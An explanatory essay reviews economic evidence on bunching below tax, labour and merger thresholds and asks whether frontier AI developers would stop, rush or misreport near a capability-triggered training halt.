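# Bunching below regulatory thresholds, and whether AI developers would build right up to the triggers for a halt

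## What bunching is, and what it is said to predict about AI halts

Many rules apply only above a fixed threshold. A British business must register for value-added tax (VAT) once its annual turnover passes a set amount, and a French employer takes on new duties at 50 employees. When crossing a threshold is costly, more firms end up just below it than if firm sizes were spread smoothly. Economists call this bunching. Some proposals would set a similar threshold for artificial intelligence, requiring training to stop once a model reached a stated level of capability. Would frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, build right up to that threshold and no further, as small businesses do with the VAT threshold?

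The answer depends on the kind of threshold. A threshold is a fixed value of some measured quantity at which a rule starts to apply, such as a number of employees, a firm's turnover, the tonnage of a warship or the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Bunching*, a review of the field by Kleven (2016), distinguishes two kinds of break. A kink is a change in the slope of the choices open to a person or firm, and a notch is a jump in their level. An income tax of 20 percent up to some income and 30 percent on every unit above it has a kink. Earning one more unit there still leaves the taxpayer richer, but by less than before. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) defines a tax notch as a point where a small change in behaviour causes a sudden change in the tax due. Crossing a notch by a single unit can therefore leave a firm worse off than if it had stayed put.

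A capability trigger is a threshold in what a model can do, or in some proxy for it, that starts a duty or a halt when reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each already published a safety framework with capability thresholds. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI models, reaching one of these thresholds brings stronger security and deployment controls. A proxy need not be anything a user would call a capability. A rule could, for instance, set its trigger on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text.

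A conditional halt attaches a heavier consequence to the trigger. Developers train as before until a model meets the trigger, and then either one developer or all of them must stop training.

That makes a conditional halt a notch, and a much steeper one than any in an income tax, because a developer whose model just passes the trigger loses the right to train further, while one whose model falls just short can continue. A halt also differs from a tax in who ends up above the threshold. Taxpayers well above a notch pay the tax and keep earning, so there are always some people there, but no developer gets far past a halt that works. Models would collect at the trigger simply because the rule stopped them there, which is compliance. Bunching in the economists' sense requires a developer that could have crossed the trigger to choose to stay below it so that the halt never begins.

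### Three predictions that are easy to confuse

"Developers will game the trigger" can mean at least three things. A developer might stop short, ending or shrinking a training run that would otherwise have passed the trigger so that it stays a little below. Developers might instead speed up toward the trigger, because if a halt would hold everyone in place, each has a reason to be ahead when it comes. Or a developer might steer, moving its effort to something the trigger does not measure, such as a skill that the official test leaves out.

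Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem 2012), a study of the Pakistani income tax, gives the standard account of who bunches. The people in the spike below a tax notch would have earned somewhat more, putting them above it, under a smooth schedule. Those whose income would have fallen below the notch anyway change nothing. A spike is thus evidence about people who held back, and if it carries over to AI at all, it bears directly only on stopping short.

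Kleven and Waseem note that if the tax bill falls at the cutoff, the people who bunch move up from below instead of down from above, and the formula for an ordinary notch no longer applies. Developers would need a similar reward for reaching a halt trigger to speed up towards it. Ordinary tax thresholds offer no such reward, so bunching at them is not evidence for or against a rush to the trigger.

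Steering is harder to identify because it can produce the same spike. A developer that holds its tested score just under the trigger while its researchers work on untested skills looks the same in a histogram of test scores as one that has simply stopped. The closest parallel in the Pakistani data comes from a second rule, which taxed each person as either a wage earner or self-employed, depending on whether self-employment income was less or more than half of their total income. Wage earners paid substantially lower rates. Kleven and Waseem found too many taxpayers with a self-employment share just under half and too few just over it, which they interpreted as people shifting income from self-employment to wages. They could see this shift because the tax office recorded both kinds of income, and a histogram cannot show a shift into an activity that nobody records.

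### How economists measure bunching

Researchers can't observe how firms would have been distributed without the rule, so they estimate this from the part of the data that the rule doesn't affect. They then compare the estimate with the actual distribution.

The researcher first sorts the cases into narrow bins and counts each bin. Kleven and Waseem used bins 100 rupees wide. The next step is to mark off a window around the threshold, wide enough to take in both the crowd below it and the thin stretch above. A smooth curve, usually a polynomial, then goes through the counts outside the window and continues across the gap. In symbols, with C the count in a bin and z the income or turnover at that bin:

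C = β₀ + β₁z + β₂z² + … + βₚzᵖ + (a separate term for each bin inside the window) + error

The separate terms account for the counts inside the window, so the extra cases below the threshold and the missing cases above it don't distort the fitted polynomial. Without those terms, the polynomial estimates how many cases each bin would have held if there were no threshold. Excess mass is the number of cases below the threshold beyond that estimate, and missing mass is the shortfall above the threshold.

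An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the fitted curve gives 100 firms per bin throughout the neighbourhood of a threshold.

| Bin | Expected | Seen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| First bin above | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Second bin above | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Third bin above | 100 | 90 | −10 |

The excess mass is 80, and the missing mass is 50 + 20 + 10, also 80. The natural interpretation is that 80 firms that would have been a little larger have stayed under the threshold. Dividing the excess mass by the expected 100 firms per bin gives an average response of 0.8 bins. If each bin covers £1,000 of turnover, the average firm would have come down to the threshold from as far as £800 above it.

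This result depends on several choices by the researchers. They often assume that the excess and missing masses are equal. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, adjust the upper edge of the window until the two match, which is reasonable if every missing firm has moved to just below the threshold but wrong if some have closed down. Researchers also use judgement to choose the width of the window and the degree of the polynomial. Kleven and Waseem picked values that made the curve look credible and then tested others.

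Rounding can also be mistaken for tax avoidance. Almost 60 percent of the self-employed in the Pakistani data reported income in even thousands, and the notches were also at round numbers. Kleven and Waseem therefore analysed the people who did not round separately, and for the full population they compared the surplus at the notches with the surplus at similar round numbers that had no notch.

### The tax evidence

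The method grew out of work on kinks, the points where a marginal tax rate changes. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) used American tax returns to look for bunching at each kink in the income tax. He found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners through the tax system, but only among the self-employed. He also found some at the income where tax liability begins, but none at any other kink.

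Saez wanted to estimate an elasticity, the percentage by which reported income rises when the share that a taxpayer keeps of each extra dollar rises by one percent. In the models of an earlier working version, Saez showed that bunching at a kink is proportional to that elasticity, so little bunching would mean little response. Little bunching could also mean that people had not noticed the kink, or that the gain was too small for them to bother adjusting. The size of a spike at a kink does not show which explanation is right.

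Notches offered a way around this. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) uses the fact that just above a notch there is usually a range of incomes that nobody should want. In Pakistan, the tax rate applied to a person's whole income and stepped up at each bracket. At 300,000 rupees it rose by 2.5 percentage points for the self-employed, which added 7,500 rupees to the bill. Someone earning 305,000 rupees would have taken home more by earning 5,000 less. Economists call such incomes dominated, and nobody would earn them if everyone knew the rules and could adjust freely. People who still do must be inattentive or unable to adjust easily, so their number measures how much these frictions reduce the response to the tax.

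The data covered every personal income tax return filed in Pakistan for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. The working version reports a sharp spike below every notch for the self-employed, with a drop immediately above. Bunching was greater where the tax rate rose more. The spike at 125,000 rupees, where the rate rose by one percentage point, was larger than the one at 110,000, where it rose by half a point. Yet between 50 and 80 percent of the self-employed who would have been in the dominated stretches without the notch stayed there, as did about 90 percent of wage earners. In the invented example, if the whole first bin above the line were dominated, the 50 firms left in it would mean that half of all firms had failed to respond, and the surplus without that friction would be 160 rather than 80. Kleven and Waseem used the same scaling to estimate that bunching without friction would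 be two to five times what they observed for the self-employed and ten times what they observed for wage earners.

A 2008 reform made it possible to check this approach. Wage earners could now choose between the old notched schedule and one with kinks. For anyone minimising tax, this replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. The spikes at the old notches disappeared, and any surplus of earners at the new kinks was too small to distinguish from chance. It is hard to think of anything other than the notches that would explain both the original spikes and their disappearance after the reform.

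The most useful finding for AI halts may be that large spikes can appear even when people are not very sensitive to taxes. The elasticities behind those spikes were only about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed, and smaller for wage earners. In the model behind these estimates, even a taxpayer with an elasticity of zero leaves the dominated stretch above a notch, whereas the same person does not respond to a kink. So a developer need not be especially averse to regulation to stop short of a halt, provided that it would lose enough by crossing the trigger. It is less certain that the friction would carry over to AI developers. The Pakistani taxpayers who stayed in dominated positions tended to have less experience of filing and show fewer signs of sophistication, and Kleven and Waseem think ignorance of the rules explains much of their behavior. A company with a legal department and billions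 at stake would presumably know where the trigger was.

The British VAT threshold provides evidence from firms. Liu and colleagues linked VAT and corporation tax records for almost a million companies from 2004 to 2015, when the threshold rose from £58,000 of turnover to £81,000. To compare years, they measured each company's distance from that year's threshold, sorted the distances into £1,000 bins and fitted a fifth-order polynomial. There is a clear excess of companies below the threshold, though the spike is less sharp than in other studies. This may be partly because corporation tax and VAT define turnover slightly differently.

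Another part comes from firms that did not mind registering. On average, 43 percent of the companies below the threshold had registered for VAT voluntarily, and about half of those registered and below it in the first year were still in that position three years later. A registered firm charges VAT on its sales but reclaims the VAT on its purchases. If its customers are also registered businesses, they can reclaim the VAT it charges them, so registration costs the firm little or even saves it money. A hairdresser or decorator selling to households lacks this advantage, because households cannot reclaim VAT. Among firms unlikely to register by choice, Liu and colleagues found more bunching where more sales went to final consumers, where purchased inputs mattered less and where competition was stiffer.

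So the same threshold can penalise one firm and make no difference to another. The same is probably true of halts. A halt that froze all developers at their current positions would hurt the leader less than the company in fourth place, and might even benefit the leader.

Raw counts from a later year suggest the scale of bunching in construction, a trade that sells largely to households. *The VAT cliff edge*, an article based on figures that the British tax authority released, reports that in 2019/20, when the threshold was £85,000, 4,445 construction businesses had turnover between £84,000 and £85,000, and 1,425 were in the next £1,000 band. The comparison uses no fitted curve, and some of the surplus may come from rounding, but a smooth distribution would not fall by two thirds from one band to the next.

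All of this treats firms as if they chose a size once. AI developers build one model after another, each more capable than the last, so a firm growing towards a threshold is the better comparison. *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (Liu, Lockwood and Tam, 2024) studies such firms. Every British firm faces the same threshold, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison, so the paper uses yearly changes in the threshold instead. A company with a turnover of £60,000 was right at the threshold in 2005/06 and £21,000 below it in 2014/15. Comparing growth at the same turnover but at different distances from the threshold separates the threshold's effect from the general tendency of larger firms to grow more slowly.

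Firms' growth began to slow about £22,000 below the threshold. The estimates all show a slowdown but differ on its size. Liu and colleagues put it at about 1 percentage point in a February 2024 version of their paper. The November 2024 version gives up to 2 points in its abstract and up to 3 in its introduction, against average growth of 7 percent a year. The slowdown continued for at least £22,000 above the threshold, with no sign that firms made up the lost growth after crossing it.

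Most of the effect seems to come from firms that never cross the threshold. Firms that started below it and eventually passed it showed no slowdown beforehand, although Liu and colleagues warn that selecting firms by their later success is bound to understate the effect on them. They cite a survey for the tax authority in which 20 percent of unregistered businesses near the threshold admitted to having done something to stay under it.

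Taken at face value, bunching means slowing down near a threshold. Developers facing a halt for the whole field might speed up instead, because they might gain a great deal by getting there before their rivals. A plumber gains nothing by reaching the VAT threshold before other plumbers.

### Real and reporting responses

Of the businesses in that survey that admitted restricting their turnover, 47 percent had closed the business or stopped advertising, 21 percent had turned down work, 16 percent had asked customers to buy the materials themselves, and about one in ten had split the business in two. Turning down work is a real response, since less gets done. When a business splits only on paper, the same work goes on and only the figure that the rule counts changes. This is a reporting response, and it looks the same as a real one in a histogram of turnover.

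Researchers have used second sources of data to tell real responses from misreporting. In Pakistan, employers report wages to the tax office separately, which leaves employees little room to misstate them. Kleven and Waseem compared the spike in these wages with the spike in taxable income and concluded that about two thirds of the wage earners' response was real. The self-employed have no employer to report their income, and Saez noted that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the bunching he found among self-employed Americans. Liu and colleagues found hints that some British firms under-reported their sales.

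The growth study, by contrast, suggests that firms really were doing less business near the threshold, because growth in their costs slowed along with growth in their turnover. This is good evidence but not conclusive, since a builder who keeps a whole job off the books may leave out the cost of its materials too.

The distinction matters more for a halt than for a tax. A firm that hides £5,000 of sales costs the treasury some revenue, but a developer that stays under a capability trigger only on paper has built the model that the halt was meant to prevent. Checks are currently weak even for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is easier to measure than capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it reviews has an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report or confirming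 that they have disclosed every relevant run.

Either kind of response also requires developers to control the quantity being measured. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) says that economists use bunching methods where people can fully manipulate that quantity, and other designs where they cannot. Training compute meets this condition well enough, since developers can estimate it before they build the model, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists among the strengths of compute thresholds. Capability is a poor fit because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes, people often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it.

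A developer that tried to stop at 99 percent of a capability trigger might end up at 90 or 105 percent. In the tax models, this kind of imprecision spreads the spike over a wider range below the threshold. Developers worried about a halt might leave a wide margin, and some would cross the trigger by accident. Testing a model repeatedly during training would make it easier to stop just short.

### The identification critique

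Economists can infer less from the size of a spike than they assumed for about a decade, according to Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, shows that without assumptions about how preferences vary across people, the amount of bunching at a kink or a notch carries no information about the size of the elasticity, even when combined with data on the rest of the income distribution.

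The estimate depends on the curve that the researcher draws across the window, which the data can't confirm. Suppose the threshold is a kink and the researcher observes only a surplus of 80 firms. If there would have been 100 firms per bin without the threshold, the average response is 0.8 of a bin. If there would have been 160, it is half a bin, and if only 40, it is two bins. The researcher can't tell from the data which is right, because the rule has moved the firms whose original positions are needed. Assuming a smooth distribution doesn't solve this, because a smooth distribution can rise and fall inside the window, and a polynomial fitted outside the window would miss the hump.

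Despite this critique, bunching can identify the elasticity if the researcher correctly specifies how preferences are distributed across the kink. Milder restrictions give upper and lower bounds. In their working paper, Blomquist and colleagues add that comparing people under different tax schedules can also identify the elasticity, as long as the distribution of preferences is the same under each schedule.

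Other economists have mostly accepted the point and asked what bunching can still show. In *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021) developed estimators that let a researcher vary the assumptions and see whether the estimate changes. When they applied these to the American tax credit with which the literature began, the estimates were robust to the choice of assumption for unmarried self-employed taxpayers but not for married ones. Dylan Moore avoids the problem by forecasting the effects of tax bracket changes directly from the bunching, without using the elasticity.

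*Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) distinguishes, probably rightly, between whether people responded to a threshold and how strongly they responded. If the distribution would otherwise have been smooth, a spike is compelling evidence that some people responded. Estimating how strongly they responded requires either further assumptions or a reference distribution, such as incomes before the threshold moved or in a place that never had one. The Pakistani reform and the moving British VAT threshold provide such comparisons, so evidence from them deserves more trust than a single histogram with a curve fitted through it.

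*Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx 2018) makes a separate criticism, that the standard method ignores how a firm's position in one year depends on its position the year before. In simulations with household incomes the method found effects too often, and in data on charities it overstated the bunching. Successive AI models depend on their predecessors at least as closely as a firm's position depends on the year before.

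Even with these limits, the bunching evidence supports predicting that developers would respond to a halt threshold, but not how large the response would be. We can't use elasticities from Pakistan or Britain to predict whether a developer would give up one percent of a model's capability to avoid a halt, or thirty percent. Data on AI won't fill this gap soon. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year each. Five companies at two runs a year would need a decade to produce 100 runs, the number in one bin of the invented example, and the frontier would have moved many times by then. Evidence on stopping short of a threshold will have to come from comparing what individual developers planned with what they built, and from older thresholds that many more firms have faced.

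## France's rules for firms with 50 employees

French labour law adds duties at several firm sizes, and lawyers and business people generally agree that costs rise most at 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) list the duties of a firm that size in the years they studied. It had to set up a works council (an elected body of employees with its own budget) and a committee on health, safety and working conditions. It also had to appoint a union representative if its workers wanted one, share profits with its staff, report its employment contracts to the administration every month, and formally assess each worker over 45. It faced greater liability for workplace accidents and higher costs when it dismissed ten or more people at once. All of these rules applied from the 50th employee, which makes the threshold a notch.

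Garicano and colleagues used tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and concentrated on manufacturing, where productivity is easier to measure. The number of firms normally falls steadily as size rises. In these records, a surplus of firms appears at about 46 employees and peaks at 49, and then the number drops sharply at 50. American firms show no such surplus, so the practicalities of running a firm of that size probably don't explain it.

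Firms were also more likely to stay at 49 employees than at nearby sizes. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees reported that number two years running, against 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52. In an average year, about 550 firms grew from 49 or fewer employees to 50 or more, while about 700 grew from 47 or fewer to 48 or more.

### Who stays at 49

To explain the pattern, Garicano and colleagues adapt a model by the economist Robert Lucas in which managers differ in ability and abler managers run larger firms. A manager of ability α with n workers produces αf(n). Each added worker contributes less than the one before, because the manager's attention is limited. If the wage is w, the firm's profit is

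αf(n) − wn, with up to 49 workers

αf(n) − τwn − F, with 50 or more

Here τ raises the cost of every worker in the firm, including the first 49, and F is a fixed cost of being above the threshold.

The least able people in this model work for others. Somewhat abler people run firms that would have fewer than 49 workers under any rules. Above them are managers who would like to employ a few more than 49 but would lose more to the new duties than they would gain by growing, so they stay at exactly 49. The ablest managers cross the threshold and pay, though they hire fewer workers than they would without the rules. A manager on the border between staying and crossing earns the same either way:

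αf(49) − 49w = αf(n) − τwn − F

According to the estimates, this manager would employ 59 people after crossing the threshold, so no firm in the model has between 50 and 58 employees. Garicano and colleagues attribute the real firms in that range to errors in measuring employment and to the expense of hiring many people at once, which can keep a growing firm there for a year or two.

The cost estimate relies on firm sizes usually following a power law. On a graph with both axes logarithmic, the number of firms falls along a straight line as size increases. A higher cost per worker shifts the part of the line above 50 employees down without changing its slope, and the size of the shift gives τ. The spike and the gap then give F.

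Garicano and colleagues estimate that for 41,067 manufacturing firms in 2000, the duties cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The estimate depends on how quickly returns diminish as a firm grows, a value they took from earlier research. Other values they tried gave estimates between 0.7 and 5.9 percent.

Surprisingly, the fixed cost was minus 94 percent of one worker's annual wage. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the records a firm has to keep for the government also help it manage its staff. A firm that hires its 50th worker therefore pays 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about a fifth of one worker's wage. At the average wage in the data, that is less than €7,000 a year. At 59 workers the cost is about €13,900, close to the €13,500 in extra profit that firms of that size make compared with firms of 49. So if the peak is real, a small cost was enough to produce it.

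### The cost to the whole economy

The same estimates imply very different losses for France depending on how far wages can fall. Large firms hire fewer workers because of the rules. If wages can fall freely, small firms hire the workers that large firms don't, and output hardly changes, but if wages can fall only part of the way, some of those workers stay unemployed.

| Loss as a share of GDP | Wages adjust fully | Wages adjust by 70 percent |
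|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying with the rules | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| Lost output | 0.02% | 2.15% |
| Total | 1.33% | 3.45% |

Counting the whole cost of compliance as a loss assumes that workers get nothing from works councils or safety committees. To support this assumption, Garicano and colleagues observe that wages do not dip above 50 employees, as they might if workers accepted lower pay in return for these benefits. They acknowledge that the calculation leaves out wider benefits, such as lower public healthcare costs from fewer accidents.

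The 70 percent figure deserves more suspicion. Garicano and colleagues say in the online appendix that they chose it so that the model would reproduce the difference in structural unemployment between France and the United States, about 2.6 percentage points. This in effect attributes the entire difference to the rules at 50 employees, which can't be right in a country with so many other labour regulations. But two other methods gave similar values, 67 and 62 percent.

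The wage assumption is also the main reason an earlier version of the paper gave different totals. In 2013, Garicano and colleagues used data for 2002 to 2007 and reported a loss below 1 percent of GDP with flexible wages and above 5 percent with rigid ones. The published 2016 version extended the data back to 1995. More importantly, it let wages in the rigid case fall by 70 percent of the full adjustment, whereas the 2013 version did not let them fall at all. New evidence about how firms behave at the threshold therefore explains little of the drop from above 5 percent to 3.4 percent. The same peak below the threshold is consistent with a small or a large loss to society, depending on how far wages can fall.

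### How much of the peak is under-reporting

Employers report the headcounts in these tax records themselves. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) compared them with social security records, which list the dates and hours of every job. Employers have much less room to falsify the social security records, because each employee's pension and other benefits depend on them. Askenazy and colleagues used these records to recalculate each firm's headcount as the tax form defines it, the average number of employees on the last day of each quarter. They also calculated each firm's size in full-time equivalents, where two half-time workers count as one. The peak at 49 disappears in both measures.

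Rebuilt headcounts could hide a real peak if they contained enough random error. Garicano and colleagues show with their model that large measurement errors make the effect of the rules almost impossible to see in a graph. Even well away from the threshold, where firms have nothing to gain by undercounting, about half declare fewer employees than the social security records imply, perhaps because they count carelessly or leave out trainees.

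The pattern of errors seems to me strong evidence that many employers choose the number they declare. Near the threshold, the share of firms declaring too few employees rises to about 70 percent. Unusually many firms with a rebuilt headcount of 50 leave out exactly one employee, unusually many with 51 leave out two, and so on, which brings the declared number to 49. Smaller peaks at 49 are still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. Random error would also produce a similar surplus of firms with 48 employees that declared 49, but Askenazy and colleagues found none.

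Why firms would do this is less clear, because the main duties legally depended on full-time equivalents, not on the headcount declared on the tax form. Yet the share of single-site firms with a works council jumps from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared headcount reaches 50, but not when the number of full-time equivalents does. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had not reported a works council election to the administration.

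Askenazy and colleagues attribute this to who could see each number. The public could get the declared headcount from the commercial courts, but unions and employees had no access to the contracts and hours needed to work out the legal figure. An outside auditor appointed by the works council could see those records, but workers needed a works council before they could appoint the auditor. A halt trigger could have the same circular flaw if outside evaluators got full access to a model only after its developer declared that the model had met the trigger.

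Garicano and colleagues had considered cheating and thought it unlikely to matter much. They pointed to heavy fines, possible prison sentences and 2,190 state inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more workers. But according to Askenazy and colleagues, those inspectors look for undeclared workers and don't check the headcount on the tax return. The tax authorities generally don't check it either, since it rarely affects the tax due.

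People can disagree about a firm's headcount even when they count honestly. One French firm refused to share its profits for 2005, saying it was below the threshold. An auditor appointed by its works council, which the firm set up later, calculated 50.31 employees for November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. They also differed by less than one employee for each of two other months. Workers went to court in 2009, and France's highest civil court ruled eight years later, in 2017. A legal dispute over a few points on an AI capability test could easily last longer than the model is in use.

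### What remains of the real response

Economists disagree about how much of the peak would remain if firms reported honestly. Moreau (2019), in *Inferring Capital-Labor Substitution from Firm-level Distortions*, compares tax and payroll data for the same firms and describes bunching in the payroll data as "much more muted". But his estimate of the surplus below the thresholds falls by only 20 to 25 percent once he accounts for evasion. On that estimate, at least three quarters of the bunching is real, whereas the graphs by Askenazy and colleagues show no visible peak.

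Garicano and colleagues had also tried the social security data and found a weaker peak. They used the statistical office's own figure for full-time equivalents, which leaves out almost a quarter of jobs, mainly short or low-paid ones. Their estimate of the cost per worker barely changed, because it comes from the downward shift of the whole line above 50, not from the peak. Askenazy and colleagues say that this lasting drop also disappears when they rebuild firm size. The two teams used different years, industries and measures, so the disagreement is unresolved. At a minimum, the sharpness of the peak at 49 in the tax data doesn't reliably show how many firms actually stopped hiring.

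Some of the evidence that firms really change how they operate also depends on the headcount they declare. Garicano and colleagues found that investment per worker rises just below 50 employees, and that annual hours per worker rise from about 1,650 to 1,710. They interpreted this as firms using machines and overtime instead of hiring. Moreau points out that under-reporting inflates capital per worker, because the firm's true capital is divided by too few people, and he finds very little real substitution of capital for labour. Under-reporting could also explain some of the extra hours per worker.

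Another way to stay small on paper is to split one company into several. This does not seem to be the main explanation for the break at 50, because Garicano and colleagues found it among independent firms as well as subsidiaries. The break became less pronounced when they added the subsidiaries of each group together, which suggests that some groups divided their workforce to stay below the threshold.

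Askenazy and colleagues also doubt that the threshold holds firms back much. On average, firms declaring 49 employees grew as much over the following year as firms declaring slightly more than 50. Ten years after first under-declaring, firms were almost as likely to be above 50 as comparable firms that had declared honestly, both in their own returns and in the rebuilt figures. Many employers seem to have under-declared to delay the duties for a few years while their firms kept growing. The comparison does not isolate the effect of under-declaring, because the firms that under-declared had already been growing faster than the others.

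Complying costs owners money. Profits just above a declared headcount of 50 are about €1,100 per employee lower than just below it, or €55,000 for the whole firm. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit sharing, but their calculation appears to contain an error. They put the works council's budget, 0.2 percent of the wage bill, at €29,000. Their graphs show a wage bill of roughly €29,000 per employee, which would make the budget about €2,900 and reduce the explained amount to about €30,000. Much of the explained amount goes to employees as shared profits, which is a loss to the owners but not to the economy.

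### Innovation below the threshold

A firm that wants to stay at 49 employees has less reason to develop a better product, since success would mean hiring. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021) that when demand rises, firms just below the threshold increase their innovation by less than other firms do. The effect is stronger for incremental innovation than for radical innovation.

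Garicano and colleagues had suggested why the two might differ. A small improvement would take a firm only slightly past 50 employees, where the extra profit may not cover the cost of the new duties. A breakthrough could take it so far past 50 that the duties would hardly matter. The rules might even encourage a firm just below the threshold to gamble on radical ideas.

The logic applies to AI only if a developer can profit from being well above the trigger. A halt would stop a developer whether its model exceeded the trigger by a little or a lot, so the halt itself would not encourage large leaps. A developer could still want a large leap if it expected to keep selling the model that set off the halt, because that model would have to earn money for longer.

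### Crossings that never happen

If a threshold does discourage growth, the effect can build up over time. A firm that stays small this year starts next year from a smaller base. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, show how this works with firms that are either small or large. Each year a share q of the small firms become large and a share h of the large ones become small. In the long run the share of large firms settles at

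q / (q + h)

If a threshold deters a fraction p of the small firms that would have crossed, the share becomes

(1 − p)q / ((1 − p)q + h)

Suppose that q and h are both 10 percent, so that half of all firms are large, and that a new threshold then deters one crossing in five. The share of firms that are large falls to 49 percent after one year and about 48 percent after two, and eventually settles at about 44 percent. Most of the effect comes after the first year, and any count of firms just below the threshold would miss much of it.

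Jysmä and colleagues tested the idea on a Finnish payroll tax. From 1973 to 2009, firms whose capital depreciation exceeded €50,500 a year paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below that threshold, close to the burden Garicano and colleagues estimated for France. The number of firms above the threshold was about 18 percent lower than it would have been without the tax, and the shortfall extended to firms at more than eight times the threshold. The tax also reduced employment, capital and value added by about 10 percent in the firms it affected. Jysmä and colleagues predicted the distribution of firms without the tax using only data from before its abolition, and the prediction closely matched the distribution afterward.

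The French evidence on long-run effects is more mixed. Moreau reports that Gourio and Roys, who assumed that firms pay the cost of crossing the threshold only once, found negligible effects on the economy as a whole. Garicano and colleagues object that firms that had 50 employees at some point in the previous five years, and so would already have paid any one-off cost, still clustered at 49. Under-reporting weakens this objection, since a firm that had once been above the threshold could declare 49 employees as easily as any other.

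Effects could build up similarly for AI developers, because a developer that held back one model to avoid a halt would have a weaker starting point for the next. The Finnish government presumably didn't want its payroll tax to shrink firms, but people who propose a halt may welcome slower progress below the trigger.

### The PACTE law

France relaxed its thresholds in May 2019 with the PACTE law. For many duties, a firm now counts as having crossed a threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it. According to Askenazy and colleagues, supporters of the change cited cost estimates such as those of Garicano and colleagues, which rest mainly on self-reported headcounts.

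The earlier rules had already allowed for temporary growth. In 2015, a firm needed a works council only after having 50 or more employees for 12 months out of the previous three years. Firms could have legally avoided the duty by dropping below 50 after 11 months, but Askenazy and colleagues found no cluster of firms that did, presumably because under-declaring their headcount was easier.

A five-year delay should reduce the incentive to stop at 49, because hiring the 50th worker no longer brings costs immediately, and a firm that expands only briefly may never face them. A halt could not use the same delay, because developers release new models several times within five years, and a halt that came five years after a model first met the trigger would be far too late.

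### How many firms crossed

In the flexible-wage estimates of Garicano and colleagues, nearly four in five of the firms that would have gained from employing more than 49 people without the rules grew past the threshold anyway. They made up 10.4 percent of firms, while another 2.9 percent stayed at 49 to avoid the duties. The firms that stayed would have had at most about 59 employees if they had crossed. If under-reporting explains part of the peak at 49, even fewer firms actually limited their size.

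The firms that crossed the threshold faced only a modest cost. AI developers could not pay to continue past a halt, so the French figures probably understate how many of them would try to stay below the trigger.

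## Merger notification in the United States

In the United States, a merger's price determines whether companies must notify regulators in advance, although the regulators' concern is lost competition. A company that owns one of a town's two dialysis clinics may pay little for the other, but the purchase would still leave patients with no choice.

Before the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, rival companies often merged quietly, hoping that regulators would discover the deal only once the businesses were too entangled to separate, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. The act requires the parties to a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and then to wait up to 30 days before closing. Parties to smaller deals can close without telling either agency, but the Clayton Act still forbids any merger, whatever its size,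 that may substantially lessen competition.

The notification threshold has been $133.9 million since 17 February 2026, up from $126.4 million, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*. The statute sets it at $50 million, and the FTC adjusts that figure every year for changes in gross national product. For deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the parties need to notify only if they are also large enough themselves to meet a size test, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*. A buyer can therefore pay several hundred million dollars for a young drug company with hardly any sales or assets without filing.

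Filing is cheap, with fees starting at $35,000, unless an agency responds with a second request, which demands further documents. Between 2001 and 2019 the agencies made 928 second requests in response to 31,056 filings, about 3 percent. These requests lasted six months on average and cost the parties an estimated $5 million to $10 million each, and 77 percent led to a challenge. Companies with a harmless deal therefore lose little by crossing the threshold, but direct competitors may lose the deal.

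### The 2001 increase

The threshold was about $15 million until 2001, when Congress raised it to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to find out what companies do when regulators stop looking. He compared deals that had become exempt with deals large enough to need notification throughout. Within each group he also compared mergers between competitors, meaning companies with the same industry code, with all other mergers. A boom or a recession should affect all of these, but an end to antitrust scrutiny should matter mainly to competitors in the newly exempt group. The estimated effect is

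(rise in competitor mergers − rise in other mergers), newly exempt deals

minus

(rise in competitor mergers − rise in other mergers), never-exempt deals

The yearly averages in Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) show how completely scrutiny disappeared. The last row is the number of investigations divided by the number of mergers.

| Yearly average | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Never exempt, 1994–2000 | Never exempt, 2002–2011 |
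|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Investigations per 100 mergers | 7.5 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

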